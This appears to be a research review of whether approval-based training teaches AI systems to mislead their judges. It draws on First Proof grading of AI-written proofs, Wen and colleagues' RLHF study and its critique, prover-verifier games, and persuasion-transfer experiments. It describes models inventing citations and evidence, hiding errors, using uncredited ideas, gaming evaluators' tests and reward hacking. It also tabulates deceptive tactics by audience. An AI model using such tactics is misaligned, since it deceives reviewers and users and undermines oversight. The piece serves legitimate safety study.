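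Yet in *Mathematicians’ assessments of the explanatory value of proofs* (Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues, 2021), 38 mathematicians agreed to an extremely high degree about how well several proofs of the same proposition explained it. Comparing proofs with one another instead of rating a single proof may have helped them agree, although they were also answering a different question. Developers often collect comparisons for approval training, so if comparison is the reason, whatever a system learned would please one mathematician would tend to please others.

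### Three rounds of First Proof

These studies mostly used short arguments written by people. The best evidence on how experts respond to research-level AI proofs comes from First Proof, a project that gives AI systems problems that mathematicians have solved but not yet published. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) launched the project in February with ten problems from its eleven authors' own research.

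The first round was open to anyone and had no formal grading. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that in the team's own tests, the public models confidently produced proofs for all ten problems, and two were correct. OpenAI said, based on expert feedback, that at least six of its unreleased model's proofs had a high chance of being correct. Mathematicians soon found possible gaps in at least one of the six. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* later said that five appeared correct. Google's system seemed to solve six, though experts disagreed about one.

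Experts seem to have approved one of OpenAI's proofs too readily, since its count dropped from six to five. But they had only days to check the work, and OpenAI claimed no more than a high chance that the proofs were correct. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reports that some first-round solutions were "nearly impossible to vet for correctness".

The organisers therefore made the second round much stricter. They ran four systems themselves: OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three "harnesses", programs that call a model many times to attempt and check a proof. In June, thirty expert referees met at Harvard to grade 39 solutions. Two or three referees graded each solution, and random animal names hid which system had written it. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the ten problems received at least one solution that passed, meaning that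 the editors rated it essentially flawless or in need of only minor revisions. Of the 39 solutions, 17 passed, 3 needed major revisions, and the editors rejected 19.

When a proof contained a gap, First Proof's referees had to choose between minor and major revisions by asking whether they would trust a mathematician in the field to fix it without anyone reviewing the fix. The organisers also told them not to mark a correct and comprehensible solution below "minor revisions", however bad its writing or citations. Both rules limit how much presentation can affect the verdict, so these referees are harder to sway than a mathematician who simply scores a proof.

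In October a third round tested five systems on ten new problems. According to First Proof (2026), every problem was solved by at least one system. ProofCouncil, a harness from an academic team, solved nine, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against pooling results from the second and third rounds, because the problems and the scoring changed.

Good writing did not explain the high scores. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) describes separate scores for correctness, exposition and attribution (crediting earlier work). Even ProofCouncil, the best system, received negative average scores for exposition on about a third of its solutions, and the referees judged the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions. Approval training therefore does not seem to have made these systems very good at pleasing mathematicians by style.

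### Where the errors were

Referees in the second round repeatedly noticed that solutions were meticulous about routine steps and vague about the hardest ones. A solution might justify a key claim by appealing to "standard arguments" or by citing a paper that did not contain it. Going by the editors' summaries, nine of the 22 failed solutions broke down at a point where the citation was false, irrelevant or insufficient.

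The crudest example came from ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which was asked to prove a proposition by Larry Guth about maps between four-dimensional boxes. Its solution stated a "Quoted Theorem" that was essentially the same proposition, attributed it to a numbered result in an earlier paper by Guth, and deduced the answer in a few lines. Guth's paper contains no such theorem. All three referees spotted this, but a reader who trusted the citation would have found nothing wrong with the deduction.

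Another of the model's solutions was harder to fault. The problem was whether a system that changes at random over time can have more than one equilibrium, meaning a distribution of states that stays the same as the system runs. The solution was presented as a complete proof that it can't, but its crucial step cited a known result as holding everywhere, when the result holds only *almost* everywhere.

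In mathematics, "almost everywhere" means everywhere except on a set of size zero. For example, "x is not 3" holds almost everywhere on the number line because its one exception has zero length. Here, a set's size is its probability under an equilibrium, so the exceptions are states with probability zero under that equilibrium. But a second equilibrium could consist entirely of such states, and the proof had to rule out a second equilibrium. The solution dropped the word "almost" and so assumed this possibility away. All three referees rejected it, and the editors remarked that a non-expert would find the error hard to isolate.

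Scientific American describes the same habits in the first round, where the models would cite a published result as stronger than it is or bury a crucial mistake deep in a tedious calculation. Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford University, one of the organisers, said the team had learned how difficult checking can be. He said the mistakes were often ones that no human who knew what the words meant would make. Mathematicians can usually assume that a human author who handles difficult terminology correctly won't make an elementary blunder, so they read the easy parts quickly, but that assumption is unsafe with an AI system.

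Some solutions used other people's ideas without credit. Three systems solved a problem by Richard Schwartz, about a mathematical version of the paper Möbius band, by adapting his published proof of a related theorem. One followed his proof line by line in places, even using the same letters as labels, without citing him. Another cited two older authors but not Schwartz. One referee, evidently Schwartz himself, found the omission shocking. The proofs were correct, so a checker would have passed them, but a reader who didn't know his proof would have credited the system with Schwartz's ideas.

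At least five of the 22 failed solutions contained an admission that they were incomplete, although one of these then continued as if it were complete.

First Proof doesn't give a false positive rate, however, because its reports list only the errors that referees found. A wrong proof that all its referees accepted would count as a success. The organisers publish the solutions and the referees' reports, so others may find such a case. The referees also worked under unusually good conditions. They were specialists who could compare a submission with the author's own solution, and they had set aside two days to do it. An ordinary evaluator who scores proofs for a developer would probably miss more errors.

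*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes OSVerify, a tool in which one AI agent proposes errors in a proof and another tests whether they are real. It found mistakes in all eleven of the OpenAI-released preprints it examined, which OpenAI's own model had missed. OSVerify also found an error in a number theory paper after three other AI systems had reviewed it over twelve rounds and found nothing wrong. Liu worked on the systems in the notes and chose the cases to show what they can do. A "mistake" can be anything from a slip to a fatal gap, so the first result doesn't mean that the eleven main theorems are false. Without a similar count for papers by people, it also isn't clear that finding mistakes in all eleven is unusual. The number theory case is more informative, because a developer who used one of those three systems as the judge during training would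 have rewarded the error.

The earlier experiments with persuasive cues showed that model judges can also be swayed by things unrelated to the mathematics. A human referee may be harder to flatter, but the solution that dropped "almost" contained no flattery and would still have convinced a reader without the right expertise, because it looked like competent mathematics.

### Paying systems to stay silent

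In the third round, the organisers tried to discourage bluffing by scoring correctness from −1 to 1. A wrong solution could lose marks, while a blank or openly partial one scored zero. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Anthropic's entry, Siege, declined to submit solutions to five of the ten problems. Three of the five it did submit were correct.

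The same scoring could serve as a reward in approval training, but it only works if the judges are good. Suppose a system has a 40% chance of being right, a solution that the judges accept earns 1, and one that they reject earns −1. Suppose also that they accept every correct solution. If they catch every error, submitting earns 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 on average, so the system does better to stay silent. But if they accept 30% of wrong solutions, the average becomes

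0.4 + (0.6 × 0.3) − (0.6 × 0.7) = 0.16

and bluffing pays. The break-even point is a false positive rate of one in six. Above that, negative marking no longer favours silence, and at any rate it gives the system a larger gain from each error that it gets past the judges, since an undetected error now earns 2 points more than a detected one instead of 1.

### Convincing errors without training in persuasion

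Daniel Litt, a University of Toronto mathematician who was not directly involved in First Proof, told Scientific American that students make errors but are "definitely not trying to make errors", whereas "the models are not very honest." Convincing errors do not show that a system was trained to persuade, because they can have more ordinary causes, but a referee who has spent a day looking for a hidden gap could understandably feel as Litt does.

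The instructions given to a model are one influence on how mathematicians judge its work. In the second round, OpenAI told the model to give complete proofs or careful citations for all intermediate statements, and not to return until it had a complete proof. A model that can't prove a step but follows those instructions as far as it can will produce a citation. The invented theorem closely resembled what OpenAI had requested, though the prompt may not entirely explain it.

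Another possible explanation is imitation. Mathematicians write that a claim follows from standard arguments, and usually it does. A language model learns the phrase from their papers and may then use it for a step that isn't standard. Like many students in exams, a model may also write out the routine steps at length simply because those are the steps it can do.

Harnesses also filter which proofs reach a referee. Suppose a model writes 100 wrong proofs, 80 with obvious errors and 20 with subtle ones, and an automatic check removes 90% of the obvious errors and 20% of the subtle ones. That leaves 8 obvious errors and 16 subtle ones, so the share of subtle errors rises from a fifth to two-thirds. An experienced referee would find the system's mistakes harder to spot, even though the model hasn't changed and nobody has rewarded it for subtlety.

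To attribute these effects to approval training, a researcher would have to compare the same model before and after it, as Wen and colleagues did outside mathematics. First Proof instead compares finished products whose makers trained them in many ways at once. It does show that these systems already make errors that could help persuade judges. A system sometimes drops an inconvenient "almost" by accident, and training could reward that omission if the judges don't notice it.

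### Taste

Mathematicians also decide which results are worth attention, and a system could learn to exploit that judgement even if all its proofs were correct. How widely this would work across mathematics depends partly on whether mathematicians share the same tastes or each field has its own.

*What makes a theorem interesting?* (Silvère Gangloff, 2026) studied which theorems people single out in Mathlib. It used three signs of interest: contributors marked the theorem as a main result of its file, someone put it on a list such as "100 theorems", or it has a name in the library, as with Fermat's little theorem. Gangloff then used a statistical model to predict these choices from features such as the length of the statement and how many layers of earlier results the proof rests on.

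To score a prediction, take one theorem that people singled out and one from the same subfield that they didn't, and ask how often the model ranks the first above the second. Guessing gives 0.5. For main results, a model fitted to the contributors' own choices scored 0.783, and one set of weights shared by all three kinds of evaluator scored 0.758. The shared weights therefore kept

(0.758 − 0.5) / (0.783 − 0.5) = 91%

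of what the model could predict beyond guessing. For the lists and the names, they kept 99% and 98%.

Gangloff found no sign that subfields such as algebra and probability have distinct tastes, despite expecting to. Weights fitted to a single subfield predicted choices in that subfield no better than weights fitted to all subfields together, and did slightly worse for main results. This may be partly because a single subfield supplies less data. Individual authors did have stable tastes of their own, but these were small compared with the tastes they all shared.

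These results suggest that a system which learned to interest algebraists would probably interest probabilists too. They do not show that it would interest anyone else, because all the evaluators were mathematicians. The features are also specific to mathematics. The shared weights favour theorems with short statements and long proofs that draw on many areas. A system rewarded by a judge with those weights could pad its proofs or add detours through other subjects, but these tactics would not help it persuade someone to buy a pension.

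The disagreements Inglis and Aberdein found don't necessarily contradict this. They asked mathematicians for opinions of one proof, while Gangloff looked at which of many thousands of theorems a community had picked out. Mathematicians can agree that a theorem matters and still disagree about whether a proof of it is beautiful.

Developers could instead use a language model to judge interest. *A Matter of Interest* (Mishra, Machino and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve models with people. In the main comparison, 63 crowdsourced participants with college mathematics rated how interesting competition problems were, from 0 to 100. A separate survey covered 48 competitors at the International Mathematical Olympiad. None of these people were research mathematicians. The models' average ratings followed the participants' fairly well, sharing between 48% and 78% of the variation. Two random halves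 of the participants shared 72% with each other, so the best models matched the participants about as closely as the participants matched one another.

But the models mostly failed to reproduce how much people differ, and they tended not to distinguish interest from difficulty. Ratings of interest and difficulty shared about 47% of their variation for a typical participant, and 90% or more for the reasoning models. A system trained to get high ratings from such a model could learn to make its work look hard, which would raise the model's ratings more reliably than people's.

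### Which tactics would work on other people?

The table below sorts the tactics by whether they seem likely to work outside mathematics. This sorting rests on argument, because the studies tested mathematicians and mathematics students, and First Proof had no lay readers. The table also shows whether a proof checker such as Lean would stop each tactic, assuming the whole proof is formal and the formal statement matches the intended one.

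| Tactic | Likely audience | Reason | Would a proof checker stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping a technical condition, such as "almost" | Mathematicians | Only they would know what the stronger result allows | Yes |
| Making claims that hold for every small case | Mostly mathematicians | It exploits a specific way of checking | Yes |
| Calling a hard step "standard" | Mostly mathematicians | Their papers often leave out routine steps, though other experts do this too | Yes |
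| Burying an error in a long calculation | Most readers | Everyone's attention runs out, in a contract as in a proof | Yes |
| Being thorough about easy points and vague about hard ones | Most readers | Visible care in one place suggests care elsewhere | Yes |
| Citing a source that doesn't support the claim | Most readers | Few people look up every source | Yes, for steps in the proof |
| Attaching a respected name | Most readers, with different names | Doubtful readers lean on authority | Yes for validity, no for importance |
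| Leaving out earlier work so that a result looks new | Most readers who don't know the field | They can't miss what they have never heard of | No |
| Padding a proof so that a result looks deep | Mathematicians, and model judges of interest | It imitates features of theorems that mathematicians single out | No |

Defenders of the narrow view point out that hiding an error in a proof takes more knowledge of mathematics than of psychology. The table therefore shows only where the same tactic could work on other readers, not that a system would try it there.

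Proof checkers stop nearly everything that depends on a false step, including almost all the errors that made First Proof's referees work so hard. They don't stop a system from taking credit for other people's ideas or exaggerating a result's importance. So a developer might sensibly use Lean to reward correctness and mathematicians to reward exposition and interest. A system trained this way would gain little by dropping an "almost" from a claim, but it could still gain by overselling. That is a smaller problem for mathematics, because the theorems would at least be true. It is less reassuring about transfer, because investors, voters and patients also fall for overselling.

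## Does training on approval teach a system to mislead its judges?

In 2024, Wen and colleagues made the before-and-after comparison that First Proof lacks, using human judges and tasks with known answers. Other researchers often cite their study as evidence that ordinary approval training makes wrong answers harder to catch, but a later look at its code has considerably weakened that claim.

### Reading questions and programs

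In the first task, a model had to choose between two possible answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice. Wen and colleagues started from Llama-2-7B, a small language model, taught it the format by imitation, and then trained it by reinforcement learning against one of two reward models. The task-specific reward model was trained on people's verdicts on answers and arguments of this kind. The general one was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, where users pick the better of two chatbots' replies.

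In the second task, the model Deepseek-Coder-7B wrote Python programs to solve algorithmic problems. There were too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so Wen and colleagues watched how people check programs and found that they typically wrote two or three simple tests. They therefore rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem, out of an average of 34. This reward matched evaluators' verdicts better than correctness did (a correlation of 0.59 against 0.49), and almost as well as evaluators matched each other (0.63).

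People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. For the reading task, 35 experienced readers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), so hardly anyone could finish one in that time. For the programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes per question and could run their own tests. Each task used 250 questions, and the judges earned more money for correct verdicts.

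| Setting | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. With the task-specific reward, evaluators were less accurate than chance. Readers used their full three minutes both before and after training, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so lack of effort doesn't explain the errors. The problem was also widespread, with between 71% and 90% of evaluators getting worse, depending on the setting. With only ten programmers, though, the result in the programming setting was barely statistically significant.

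Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rate only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong. The reading task offered only two answers per question, so both versions must have chosen the same wrong one, and only their arguments for it differed. This is close to the manipulation test described earlier, which holds the error fixed and varies the presentation. The programming task gives weaker evidence because two wrong programs can contain different bugs, and the later program's bug may simply be harder to find.

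### The same models trained on correctness

Reinforcement learning might make wrong answers more convincing whether or not it rewards approval, by removing crude mistakes and leaving subtle ones. If that fully explained the effect, a mathematical system trained only on machine-checked proofs would also give more convincing wrong answers.

In an appendix, Wen and colleagues test this by training the models again with a reward for correctness. The reading model earned the reward only for choosing the right answer, and the programming model only for passing every test. People then judged the results on 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The false positive rate increased much less than it had under the original rewards, so most of the original increase came from what the training rewarded.

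This control is the most important part of the study for mathematics because it compares a developer's two options, rewarding proofs that satisfy a checker and rewarding proofs that satisfy a reader. One weakness is that the correctness reward in the reading task did not depend on the argument, so the model had no reason to argue well. Its explanations were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often said they were unsure, which counted as not approving. The control therefore shows that a model with no incentive to convince people misleads them less, but it leaves untested how people would fare against a model trained to be both right and clear.

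### What the models learned to do

The reading model invented evidence before and after training. Before training, the inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and evaluators noticed. Afterwards, they were more convincing. On a question about what would happen if funds were redirected towards open-access journals, the model chose the wrong answer, that publishers would have more money. The trained version supported this with impressive figures about gains to the British and American economies. The figures had no bearing on publishers' income, but the evaluator wrote that they showed the answer was right.

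The trained model also stopped contradicting itself. In one case, the untrained version began by defending answer A and ended by defending answer B, which revealed that its argument was flawed. After training, the model defended one answer throughout, and its faulty causal reasoning became subtler.

The trained model's programs were good at passing the tests that evaluators wrote. In one example, the untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the dataset's tests but failed the first test the evaluator tried. The trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the dataset's tests but passed all of the evaluator's. Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to predict which tests people would write.

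A simpler explanation is that the system exploits how its judges check, which doesn't require a model of the judges themselves. A program that handles two simple cases will probably handle a third, no matter who chooses it. Similarly, a false theorem that holds for small numbers will probably pass if a mathematician tries only a few of them. The system would gain nothing from this habit with people who check in some other way.

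The trained programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, which pushed evaluators into relying on their tests. The reward came from running the code, which doesn't measure how readable it is to a person, so training never directly rewarded confusing anyone. The tangled code therefore doesn't show that the model had learned to hide its bugs. Perhaps the tidy habits it had picked up by imitation decayed once nothing rewarded them.

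### A reward model that never saw the passage

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) report problems they found in the study's code while trying to build on it. Neither reward model for the reading task received the passage during training, only the question, the two answers and the argument to be scored. The model writing the arguments received only the opening of the passage, because the code cut it off after a few hundred tokens. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare the shortened passages with the full ones, and it judged that 86–88% of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer the question.

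A judge in that position can't reward right answers because it can't recognise them, and the writer usually can't work them out. The writer can therefore learn only how to sound right. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original setup, the trained models gave the same letter about 98% of the time. The starting model that Wen and colleagues had released already chose B in 88.5% of cases. The trained models seem to be defending a habitual answer with a plausible argument, more than choosing answers to suit the judge.

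Chandna and colleagues then fixed the setup for the general reward model. They gave both models the full passage, revised the prompts, had the model reason before it answered, and switched to the newer Llama-3.1-8B, which can take in longer texts. With these changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original setup accuracy fell from about 52% to about 50%.

In a follow-up test, they reintroduced the missing-passage problem but kept the new model and prompts. Accuracy stayed near chance, as expected, but they no longer saw the reward rise while accuracy fell, the pattern they had set out to explain. The missing text therefore explains why the original model couldn't learn to answer correctly, but the older model or the old prompts must also have contributed to the reward hacking.

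They also didn't repeat the part with human judges, and that leaves a large gap. They counted a run as reward hacking only if the reward went up while accuracy went down. A model can become more accurate overall and still get better at defending its remaining wrong answers. Suppose the repaired model's false positive rate had risen just as much as in the original task-specific setting, from 41% to 65%. The share of all answers that were wrong and approved would then be

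before: 51% wrong × 41% accepted = 21%

after: 28% wrong × 65% accepted = 18%

Evaluators would let through slightly fewer errors, and a developer would reasonably call the training a success, even though each remaining error had become much harder to catch. Nobody knows whether this happened, because no one showed people the repaired model's answers.

The programming result has held up better. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have favoured dense programs and could partly explain why they became harder to read. Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect, but they didn't rerun the experiment in full.

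Wen and colleagues replied in a statement that Chandna and colleagues printed with a longer version of the critique. They said the reward models' flaws were intentional and meant to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text. They also said that they had neither instructed the model to deceive nor directly rewarded deception, and that popular training software commonly cuts off long inputs. A reader of *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the original forum post of the critique, objected that the 2024 paper had presented its setup as natural. The objection is fair, because the paper's main text describes a "standard RLHF pipeline" (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for approval training) and doesn't discuss the passage's absence from the task-specific reward model's inputs, although an appendix table lists those inputs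 without it.

We therefore can't infer from the reading result how often ordinary approval training misleads people. The result still shows that arguments shaped by a judge who couldn't check them later fooled people who had the passage but too little time to use it. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they say systems have misled people in real products that learned from their users' reactions.

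The faulty setup also resembles research mathematics in two ways. A system given an open problem often can't solve it, just as the reading model often couldn't find the answer. A grader sees the whole proof but usually not the papers it cites, and bad citations caused many of the failures in First Proof. A developer who trains on hard problems with a grader that can't look anything up would recreate part of the flaw even with no bug in the code.

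### Provers and verifiers

The closest mathematical experiment used primary-school problems. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained two models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family. A large "prover" wrote solutions, and a much smaller "verifier" scored how convincing they were. In the main run, the verifier's training used about a thousandth as much computation as the prover's. The researchers knew the right answer to every problem, so they could reward correctness and persuasion separately.

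The prover got the highest reward for convincing solutions that were right when it was told to be helpful, and wrong when it was told to be "sneaky". In each new round, the researchers trained a fresh verifier on a mixture that included solutions from earlier rounds, so that it could learn from the tricks that had fooled its predecessors. The ideal verifier would accept the helpful prover's correct solutions and never accept a wrong solution from any sneaky prover of the same kind.

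The wrong solutions changed a great deal. In an early one, for a problem about how many of 120 glasses of lemonade remain after 60% are sold, the prover rambled about the meaning of the word "lemonade" and the seller's relatives. A later problem was about two flatmates splitting the cost of paint for 1,150 square feet of wall, at $50 a gallon, with each gallon covering 400 square feet. The solution was neatly set out, and its only error was giving 1150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875. This led to four gallons instead of three, and a cost of $100 per flatmate instead of $75.

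In the main human study, 75 people gave 15,983 verdicts on solutions, with a limit of 45 seconds per solution. The helpful prover's solutions became easier to judge from round to round. By the end, people judged them about as accurately as the starting model's solutions, although the prover solved many more problems than that model did.

A prover trained only on correct final answers solved even more problems, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became almost unintelligible. People judged them more slowly and less accurately. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI pits AI models against each other to produce clearer more verifiable text*, they made nearly twice as many errors as they did with solutions from the prover-verifier method. Rewarding only correctness thus avoids rewarding bluffing, but it doesn't keep the work readable. This is consistent with the control by Wen and colleagues,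 since a solution can confuse readers without convincing them that it's correct. Kirchner and colleagues report overall accuracy, so it isn't clear whether their judges mostly accepted wrong solutions or rejected right ones.

The evidence that sneaky solutions fooled people is much weaker, coming from an earlier pilot in which ten people had a minute per solution. Their accuracy fell from one round to the next, which the paper's abstract reports without qualification. But they saw the rounds in order over a month, so growing boredom, as well as subtler solutions, could explain the decline, and Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed. The sneaky prover had also been told to insert a flaw and rewarded for getting the answer wrong, so even a perfect version of this test would measure how well a system can mislead people, not whether it would do so unasked.

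Another of their training schemes is closer to ordinary approval training. The prover had no assigned role, and its only reward was the verifier's score. Against the weaker verifiers, it learned to exploit the score, and the researchers stopped a round once fewer than 20% of its solutions were correct. In the same flawed pilot, people's accuracy in judging the prover's solutions did not differ significantly between rounds. This is weak evidence about whether approval training misleads people, because the comparison was between rounds of that training, rather than between the model before and after it.

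How easily a prover could exploit its verifier depended heavily on the verifier. Kirchner and colleagues attacked their verifiers with three kinds of newly trained prover:

- Verifiers with a thousandth of the prover's computation remained open to two of the three attacks until the fifth round of training.
- Verifiers with a hundredth of it withstood all three attacks after the first round, at least within the 8,000 training steps allowed.

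The smallest verifier, with a ten-thousandth of the prover's computation, led the prover to write gibberish. Asked the age of a girl's father, which was 45, one prover wrote a paragraph saying it would introduce "useful concepts" and then answered 385 dollars. Whatever the prover learned about its judge from this would not work on a person. A verifier as large as the prover also had a problem: it didn't become more robust over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily simulate the mistakes of a judge that resembles it, though they can't rule out poor settings as the cause. If they are right, a developer who uses a copy of the prover as the grader makes the grader's mistakes easier for the prover to simulate.

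These experiments show some transfer, but only from one judge to another within the same kind of work. Arguments from a model trained on a reward model misled human readers, and solutions written for a small verifier became easier for people to judge in some cases and, less certainly, harder in others. Wen and colleagues tested each model on the task it had been trained for, and Kirchner and colleagues used a single set of school math problems. Neither study tested its models on unrelated tasks, such as recommending an investment or arguing about politics.

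### Proofs without an answer key

Kirchner and colleagues could improve their verifier because every problem had a known answer. A research-level proof usually has none, so the grader has to judge correctly without one. DeepSeek's success on contest problems suggests that this can work up to a point, but the errors a grader continues to accept remain a danger.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* works out mathematically when such errors take over. Suppose a grader accepts every correct output and some wrong ones. If it accepts a share p of all outputs, and a share q of those are wrong, then

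share of outputs that are correct = p × (1 − q)

Suppose a grader accepts half of all proofs and a fifth of those are wrong, so 40% of all proofs are both accepted and correct. Training then raises acceptance to 60%. If 30% of accepted proofs are now wrong, the share of all proofs that are accepted and correct rises to 42%. If 40% are wrong, that share falls to 36%, even though the reward has increased by the same amount. The process can also reinforce itself, because as the grader accepts more wrong proofs, more of the reward comes from them.

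A developer can't detect this from the training record, however complete. The grader gives the same verdicts whether the proofs it accepts are right or wrong, so the record of prompts, proofs and scores would look the same in either case. The paper proves that no monitor using only that record can tell the difference, assuming the grader never changes and never rejects correct work. These assumptions are unrealistic for mathematicians, but relaxing the second hardly makes detection easier.

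Auditing a sample of accepted outputs for correctness and using the findings in training does help. In an experiment with a language model, audits reversed the decline, making accepted errors rarer and correct answers more common.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* proposes training one model purely for correctness and a second, a "translator", to rewrite its solutions in a form that weaker systems can check. This is meant to recover the accuracy that Kirchner and colleagues lost by training a single model to do both. It would also limit what the translator can do to please a judge, since it has to keep the solution it receives. But if that solution is wrong, a translator rewarded for approval would still gain by making the error hard to see.

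For proofs that Lean can't yet check, the auditors would have to be mathematicians with much more time than the original graders and access to the cited papers. They would also need to make different mistakes from the graders, since they wouldn't catch errors that they would make themselves.

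## Does skill at persuading one audience carry over to others?

The models in Wen and colleagues' experiments misled people while doing the one task they had practised. A more direct test of how widely such a skill applies is to train a persuader on one audience and measure its success with another, before and after training. Several groups have done roughly this since 2025, using language models as the audiences because a researcher can run thousands of conversations with them cheaply.

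### Trained on one model, tested on two others

Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to argue for claims taken mostly from online debates. Its audience was a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, which gave its position on a seven-point scale from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support". The persuader received a higher reward the further the audience moved towards the claim. Cheng and You then tested the persuader on that audience and on two models not used in training. The table gives the average movement after three rounds of conversation, for one of their two training methods.

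| Audience | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (used in training) | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Mistral-7B (new) | 1.34 | 1.67 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (new) | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.06 |

The other training method gave gains of 0.17, 0.24 and 0.07. By the measure used in the earlier toy calculation, about 190% of the gain in the table carried over to Mistral and 35% to Qwen. Cheng and You conclude that the persuader had not simply learned to exploit its training audience. That seems right for Mistral, since a trick that worked only on Llama would have produced no gain there. The evidence from Qwen is weaker. On claims from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, training slightly reduced the persuader's effect on Qwen, from 0.69 to 0.65.

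After training, the persuader moved Mistral by 1.67 and Llama by 0.38. Most of that difference reflects how easily Mistral changes its position rather than transfer, because the "before" column shows that the untrained persuader had already moved Mistral by 1.34. DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model without this training, also moved Mistral furthest (1.81, against 1.27 for Llama and 1.06 for Qwen).

The experiment also says little about manipulation, because Cheng and You designed it around honest persuasion. They built on an economic theory called Bayesian persuasion, in which a sender influences a rational receiver by choosing what information to reveal. An example with invented numbers shows how strong this can be. Suppose a referee knows that 30% of a system's proofs are right, and accepts a proof if it is at least as likely to be right as wrong. If she learns nothing more, she rejects them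 all. If the system reveals the truth about every proof, she accepts 30%. But suppose it attaches a "recommended" label to all the right proofs and to three in seven of the wrong ones. The label then covers 60% of the proofs, and half of those are right:

share of labelled proofs that are right = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.5

She therefore accepts every labelled proof. She knows the labelling rule and reasons correctly, yet her false positive rate is 43%. This method doesn't exploit any quirk of hers, so it should work on any reader who reasons as well as she does.

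Cheng and You report that their trained model learned to include more information and to be better calibrated. If so, some of what carried over was better argument. A good argument should work on more audiences than a trick would, so success with a new audience alone isn't evidence that manipulation transfers. To test for manipulation, an experimenter would need claims known to be false, or proofs whose error is held constant.

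### Stubborn characters with hidden reasons

In a later experiment with more difficult audiences, *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) had a language model, Qwen3-14B, play characters with hidden reasons for resisting a proposal. One was a hospital's chief of critical care, who had helped to pioneer the sepsis protocol he was now supposed to give up. He secretly feared that changing it would reopen a review of two complications. The persuader, a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, had information about his work on the protocol but not about this fear or how he would resist. In the tests, it had up to ten turns to win his agreement.

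During training, the researchers put three private yes-or-no questions to the audience model after each reply, such as whether it was now more open to the proposal. The answers never entered the conversation. For each question, the researchers subtracted the model's probability of answering "no" from its probability of answering "yes". The average over the three questions is the character's belief, B, which lies between −1 and 1. Part of the persuader's reward for each turn was then

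reward for turn t = (Bₜ − Bₜ₋₁) / 2

The rest came from the character's final decision and from a judge model's score for strategy. On 120 new scenarios, training raised the share of conversations ending in full acceptance from 5.0% to 52.5%, compared with 35.8% for the best version trained without the private questions. A developer could read the probabilities of a model that stands in for a mathematician, though nobody can read a mathematician's thoughts directly.

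Doubling the weight of these questions backfired. The best resulting persuader moved the characters' beliefs just as far but got full acceptance in only 30.0% of conversations. Asking about a character's concerns raised the measured belief most, while spelling out who would do what, and when, did most to win acceptance. So even with direct access to an audience's reactions, training can produce a persuader that makes its audience feel understood without getting its agreement.

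Liu and colleagues then tested the trained persuader on two new audiences, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, using 60 of the scenarios. Each column of the table shows how often one persuader won full acceptance, and only the one in the first column had this training.

| Audience | Trained Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B (used in training) | 51.7% | 18.3% | 23.3% | 21.7% |
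| GPT-5.6 Luna (new) | 75.0% | 11.7% | 23.3% | 38.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (new) | 45.0% | 10.0% | 18.3% | 28.3% |

The researchers did not test the untrained Qwen3-4B on the new audiences, which would have been the most useful comparison. The other persuaders offer a rough substitute. The trained model beat the best of them by 28 points with its training audience, 37 with GPT-5.6 Luna and 17 with Claude Haiku 4.5, so at least some of its advantage seems to have carried over. That advantage depends partly on what counts as success. If conditional acceptances also count, the trained model and GPT-5.6 Luna tie at 76.7% when persuading Claude Haiku 4.5. The samples are also small, and the gap between 51.7% and 45.0% is four conversations.

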